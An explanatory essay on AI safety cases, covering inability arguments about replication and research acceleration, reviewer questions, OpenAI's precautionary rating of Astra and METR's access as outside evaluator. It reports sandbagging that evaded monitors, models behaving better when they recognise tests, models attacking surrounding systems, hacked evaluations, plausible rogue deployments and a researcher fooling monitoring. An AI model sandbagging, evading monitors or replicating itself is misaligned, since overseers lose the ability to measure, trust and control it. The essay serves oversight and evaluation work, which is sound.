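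In the last step, the side-claim about full ability has two parts, because testers may elicit a model's abilities poorly or the model may deliberately hold back, which is called sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging as a minor issue for misuse and, in 2024, thought frontier models very unlikely to be capable of it. It matters much more for replication, where the model is the actor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. The developer of a similar model can therefore no longer dismiss this defeater as beyond the model's ability.

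### An invented model

All the numbers in this example are assumed. A developer wants to sell access to a new model that runs on the developer's own servers, and has to show that the model could not replace AI researchers in the coming year. A separate branch of the case, with a randomised trial, covers the claim that the model could not speed researchers up by assisting them.

In the developer's risk model, an AI company replaces its staff with thousands of copies of the model. The proxy tasks are research engineering problems, and the threshold is a 50% time horizon of 8 hours. The developer justifies this threshold by pointing out that research projects take weeks. On a time-horizon curve with a steepness of 1, a model at the threshold would complete a 200-hour project about 4% of the time.

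In the tests, the model works alone, without refusals, in the best harness that the developer and an outside team could build. Its measured horizon is 30 minutes. The developer allows for a fourfold gain from better prompts and harnesses during the year, which would raise the horizon to 2 hours, a quarter of the threshold.

Now suppose that the developer releases the model's parameters. Since nobody can recall the copies, the developer raises the allowance from 4 to 20:

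| | On the developer's servers | Parameters released |
|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Allowance for later gains | 4 times | 20 times |
| Horizon after those gains | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Threshold | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Remaining margin | 4 times | None |

Once the developer releases the model's parameters, the case fails, although neither the model nor its test results have changed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition under which a safety case applies to "a given application in a given operating environment". The release changes that environment, so the developer needs a new case.

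With an allowance of 20, the model would pass only if its measured horizon were below 24 minutes, or below 6 minutes to keep the fourfold margin. The developer could also lower the allowance to 15, which would give 7.5 hours, and the model would pass. A reviewer should be suspicious of this change unless the developer can justify it without reference to the result. It is safer to fix the threshold and the allowance before anyone runs the tests.

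The original case is fairly robust to measurement errors. In METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the top of the range was about 2.2 times the estimate. If the invented model's true horizon were also 2.2 times the measured one, it would reach about 4.4 hours after later gains. The margin would shrink to a factor of slightly less than two, but the model would still be below the threshold.

However, the developer cannot use the same numbers to show that the model cannot replicate. Suppose a skilled person needs 8 hours to get a machine and set up a lasting copy there. A model with a horizon of 2 hours would succeed at 8-hour tasks about 20% of the time, and even with its measured horizon of 30 minutes, it would succeed about 6% of the time. These rates may be tolerable for research, where the harm requires many long projects to succeed, but not for replication, where a few successes might be enough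 to start a growing population. The replication branch therefore needs direct tests with many attempts, including tasks much easier than actual replication.

### What a reviewer should ask

Safety cases usually involve three parties, according to Buhl and colleagues. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer assesses it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. The reviewer of a case about replication or research can ask the following questions in order, since a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant.

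1. Does the case cover the easiest route to the harm? A weak answer has a broad claim and narrow tests, for instance when a developer claims that its model cannot replicate but has only tested whether it can break into a well-defended server. Another bad sign is a list of risk models with no explanation of how the developer found them or which ones it rejected.

2. Who did the elicitation? The reviewer needs to know how many people worked on it, for how long, with what budget and on which version of the model. An answer is weak if the developer says only that it followed best practice, or if the sole testers were people whose product was waiting for the result. Goemans and colleagues want testers to continue until they see no more accidental failures and further effort gains little.

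3. Did anybody read the failures run by run? A developer that gives only a success rate may not know whether the model lacked the skill, refused, ran out of tokens or met a broken tool. Successful runs need reading too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes apparently successful runs on long tasks in which the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way. Goemans and colleagues recommend that an independent reviewer see the transcripts as well as the report.

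4. What would end the claim? A good answer includes an expiry date, a test score and specific events, such as a new harness or a similar model passing the same test. It also names the person who has to act. A promise to keep monitoring developments is a weak answer, because nobody can tell when the developer has broken it.

5. Who could check all this? The answer is weak if the developer chose the only outside reviewer, withheld the evidence that mattered most and could stop the reviewer from publishing.

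A case can have good evidence for every claim and still depend on one fragile method. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters for a reworked version of DeepMind's scheming case. One is that two of the case's inability claims depend on the same kind of proxy evaluation. If that kind of evaluation misses an ability, both claims may fail, so a reviewer should not count them as independent support.

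### When the developer cannot exclude the capability

A developer may be unable to show whether a model has a particular ability. OpenAI was in this position in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. According to the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but treated it as High and turned on the safeguards for that level. OpenAI did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

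Under this approach, doubt counts against the developer. A precautionary rating can cost money and annoy users with unnecessary restrictions, but wrongly claiming that a model lacks a capability could leave a dangerous model without safeguards. As with Anthropic's treatment of CB-1, the precautionary rating does not establish what the model can do.

OpenAI faced the same kind of decision with Astra at a higher level. Its framework rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that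 did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training and testing.

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws during it. Astra also succeeded against a well-defended browser and operating system in expert-led tests.

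Contamination of this kind raises scores, so it matters when a developer wants to show that a model has an ability. It is less of a problem when the developer wants to show that the model lacks one, because a failure is more convincing if the model may have seen the answers.

Once a developer can no longer claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability, it has to rely on safeguards or on evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI used both for Astra because it thought malicious people might use the model to cause harm, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

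Safeguards are the main defense against malicious users. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with the remaining 8.5% chance of success, would get past the refusals at least once about 59% of the time. The case therefore also depends on OpenAI's other safeguards, such as classifiers and detection of suspicious accounts.

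For unauthorised actions, OpenAI relied on monitoring and behavioural tests. One type of test gave models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. How much Astra's result proves depends on the number and variety of tests, as with failed attempts at replication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges, in a correction from September 9, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Forkast reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of this recognition in 41.1% of samples when Astra reasoned at length.

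Moving to safeguards therefore replaces one set of difficult side-claims with another, but it can still be the better choice. The reworked DeepMind case also turns to safeguards, and its reviewers note that many of the defeaters would have been fatal to an argument from inability alone. They see strong reasons to remove the inability branch altogether.

The move is easier for replication than for research acceleration. A company can guard a model's parameters, restrict its access to outside machines and look for copies without conflicting with its own plans. But the company usually wants its research to go faster, so it has no reason to make its models refuse to help. It would have to argue that the acceleration is safe, for example because the models doing the research behave well, nobody can steal the results, and the company is able and willing to slow down.

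### What outside evaluators could see in 2026

An outsider needs enough access to answer the reviewer's questions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate".

Some evaluators got much better access during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. Separately, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its monitoring systems with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately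 if they had also covered his or her notes and planning, as they would cover a model's reasoning.

METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. This limit is useful, but it depends on the companies' investigations and shutdowns, so it does not show that the models are inherently incapable. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

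In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. The same month, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the access of its own risk assessment teams, with company computers and office space. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the company's three tiers:

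| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Third, METR | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

Redactions must fall into narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the redacted material. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is imperfect because a bank cannot choose its supervisor or end the supervision.

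Even METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. The lack of architectural details limits how well it can check arguments that depend on how a system is built. In its earlier report on the four companies, METR did use some architectural information to argue that their most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Such evidence can settle whether monitoring works, so a safety case that relies on it needs a reviewer who is allowed to see it.

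Evaluators who are given access may still not be independent. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but has received access and free use of models from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that those who work inside a company should have no other significant business with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The same article notes that the whole arrangement is voluntary.

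Reviewers also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying that they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, letting evaluators interview staff in private, as METR proposes, would make employees less likely to keep a weakness in a safety case to themselves.

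### Whether written cases are worth having

The strongest reason to write a safety case is that it exposes assumptions. DeepMind's reviewers could find the error about stealth and situational awareness because the company had written down how the two fit together. If it had published only test scores and a conclusion, the reviewers would have had to guess at the reasoning. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report had a similar benefit. METR issued an updated review that took account of planned changes to the report, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version accordingly.

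Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case lets developers use the methods best suited to a system, while a checklist of required tests can quickly become outdated. They also say that practitioners in other industries mostly consider safety cases effective, though people who write them for a living are not neutral judges.

Self-assessment is a serious weakness. A developer that writes its own case can choose an easy threshold, tasks its model does badly, and a small allowance for later gains, all without making a false statement. An outside reviewer can catch some of this, but only if they see the alternatives the developer rejected.

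A neat diagram can also create more confidence than the evidence supports. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as simply true or false, and suggest that later versions assign probabilities. The effect can be large. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five side-claims in the adapted template. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

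If five side-claims are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77% if they are independent, and anywhere from 75% to 95% if they are not. A reader who sees five well-supported side-claims might easily be more than 77% confident that they all hold. If any of them is false, the case no longer shows that the model is safe, though the model may not be dangerous.

Goemans and colleagues consider completeness perhaps the core challenge. Even a developer that lists risk models and test settings carefully cannot easily show that the list has no gaps. This problem is manageable for a weak model that falls far short on every listed route, because a missing route would have to be much easier than all of them for the model to succeed. The problem is much worse for a frontier model, which may be able to do many things that nobody thought to test.

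Some people who work on AI safety object more fundamentally that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance cases, which show a very low risk of catastrophe, for systems that outperform the best human experts. Such a case would need security that can withstand the most determined attacks by leading states, and strong evidence that the system is not scheming. If the evidence still left a 3% chance of scheming, and the company wanted the risk of catastrophe to be below 0.25%, it would have to reduce the risk another twelvefold by other means. Waiting for strong enough evidence could take years, and a company that stopped alone would fall behind competitors who might be less careful. On this view, a company that cannot make the case will probably proceed anyway.

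The argument concerns very capable systems, so it does not count against an inability case for a small model, which takes little work to write and may well be true. For stronger systems, it suggests that developers and reviewers should put less effort into proving safety and more into finding evidence of danger clear enough to persuade a company or government to act. The same tests can often serve both purposes, but only if someone decides beforehand what will happen when a model passes them.

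OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence that a company will accept delays when it cannot show that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, and released the model only after strengthening its safeguards. But the release came less than four weeks after the first announcement, and OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.
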